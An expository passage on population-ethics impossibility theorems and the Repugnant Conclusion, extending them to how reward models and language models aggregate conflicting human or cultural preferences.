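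Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion must still decide whether to accept a harsher one, which Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It says that a very happy population can be worse than one containing any number of terrible lives, as long as the second population also has enough lives barely worth living. For example, the Total View ranks 100 people at −50 together with 5,201 people at 1 above A's four people at 50. Someone could accept the original conclusion and reject this one by giving suffering extra weight.

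Arrhenius's 2011 theorem is designed to block that position. It replaces Quality with a condition only slightly stronger than avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof and proved a slightly weaker theorem, in which the background population may depend on how many terrible lives there are and how bad they are. Thomas thinks the result is not much less repugnant.

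Budolfson and Spears completely reject the requirement that a theory avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Their definition of the conclusion is wider than Parfit's and covers additions to an existing population. If every plausible theory implies the conclusion in this wider sense, avoiding it can't be a reason to prefer one theory to another. Impossibility theorems that assume we must avoid it then lose much of their force, though someone who keeps Parfit's definition can still insist on Quality.

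They also argue that the disagreement rarely affects policy. Even if birth and death rates had moved immediately to replacement levels, the world population in 2050 would be about 9 billion instead of 10 billion. They estimate that this would reduce carbon emissions by only 10%, at a time when emissions need to be close to zero. All plausible theories are therefore likely to favour cutting emissions as fast as is politically possible. This argument is strong for climate policy, where the realistic options are limited, but less convincing for Greaves and Ord's cases of extinction and space settlement, in which the future population could differ by many orders of magnitude.

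Eckersley argues, more cautiously, that it would be irresponsible to build any one of the disputed conclusions into high-stakes systems while people remain so uncertain and divided about them. This is a reason not to hide the choice inside software, but it doesn't refute the Total View. A system that leaves the comparison undecided will also still affect who exists.

### Learned rankings and language models

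Eckersley argues that the theorem still applies when a system learns from people's judgements instead of using a formula written by its developers, if the result is a function that gives every outcome a number.

Suppose people compare P with Q, Q with R, R with S and S with P, and 90% of them follow the relevant condition each time. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model has to fit these answers with one score for each population. The score differences around the cycle must add up to zero, so the best fit gives all four populations the same score and predicts an even split on every question. The model therefore treats R and S as equally good, even though everyone in S is better off and 90% of people said S was better.

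In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make the broader claim that no single language model can behave acceptably by the standards of all cultural groups. In their setup, each group judges every possible action in a situation acceptable or unacceptable, and a model is universally aligned only if everything it might do is acceptable to every group. They assume that each group is consistent, that at least two groups disagree about some action, and that the model can't succeed just by refusing to respond.

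Those assumptions aren't enough to prove the claim. Two groups might disagree about whether a model should praise a politician but both accept a neutral summary of the politician's record. A model that gave the summary would satisfy both groups. The impossibility follows only if some situation has no response that all groups accept, and in that case it follows directly.

Habib and colleagues' other results concern compromises that satisfy nobody. If each of several groups accepts only its own preferred action, a model that chooses among those actions with equal probability will sometimes do something unacceptable to every group. Always following one group would at least satisfy that group, but would be unfair to the rest. In a version with degrees of approval, each group gives its favourite action a score of 1 and every other action a low score. With equal chances, a group's expected approval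 is

low score + (1 − low score) / number of groups.

If the low score is 0.1 and each group needs at least 0.4 to be satisfied, the model can satisfy three groups but not four, since with four the expected approval falls to 0.325. This assumes there is no compromise like C. An action that every group scored at 0.6 would satisfy all of them, however many there were.

The two kinds of impossibility therefore need different remedies. Habib and colleagues address disagreement between groups, so a response that everyone accepts, or different models for different groups, can solve the problem in a particular case. Arrhenius's conditions are meant to appeal to a single person, and would conflict even if everyone agreed with all of them.

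Habib and colleagues also recommend collecting more than choices between two answers. People could mark several answers as acceptable, veto some, or leave others unranked. This would help with a problem Eckersley raised in 2019. When someone can't choose between options, training methods treat that as either no information or a sign that the person finds them about equally good. A model trained on the richer data could learn that people are torn between P and S but sure that S is better than R.
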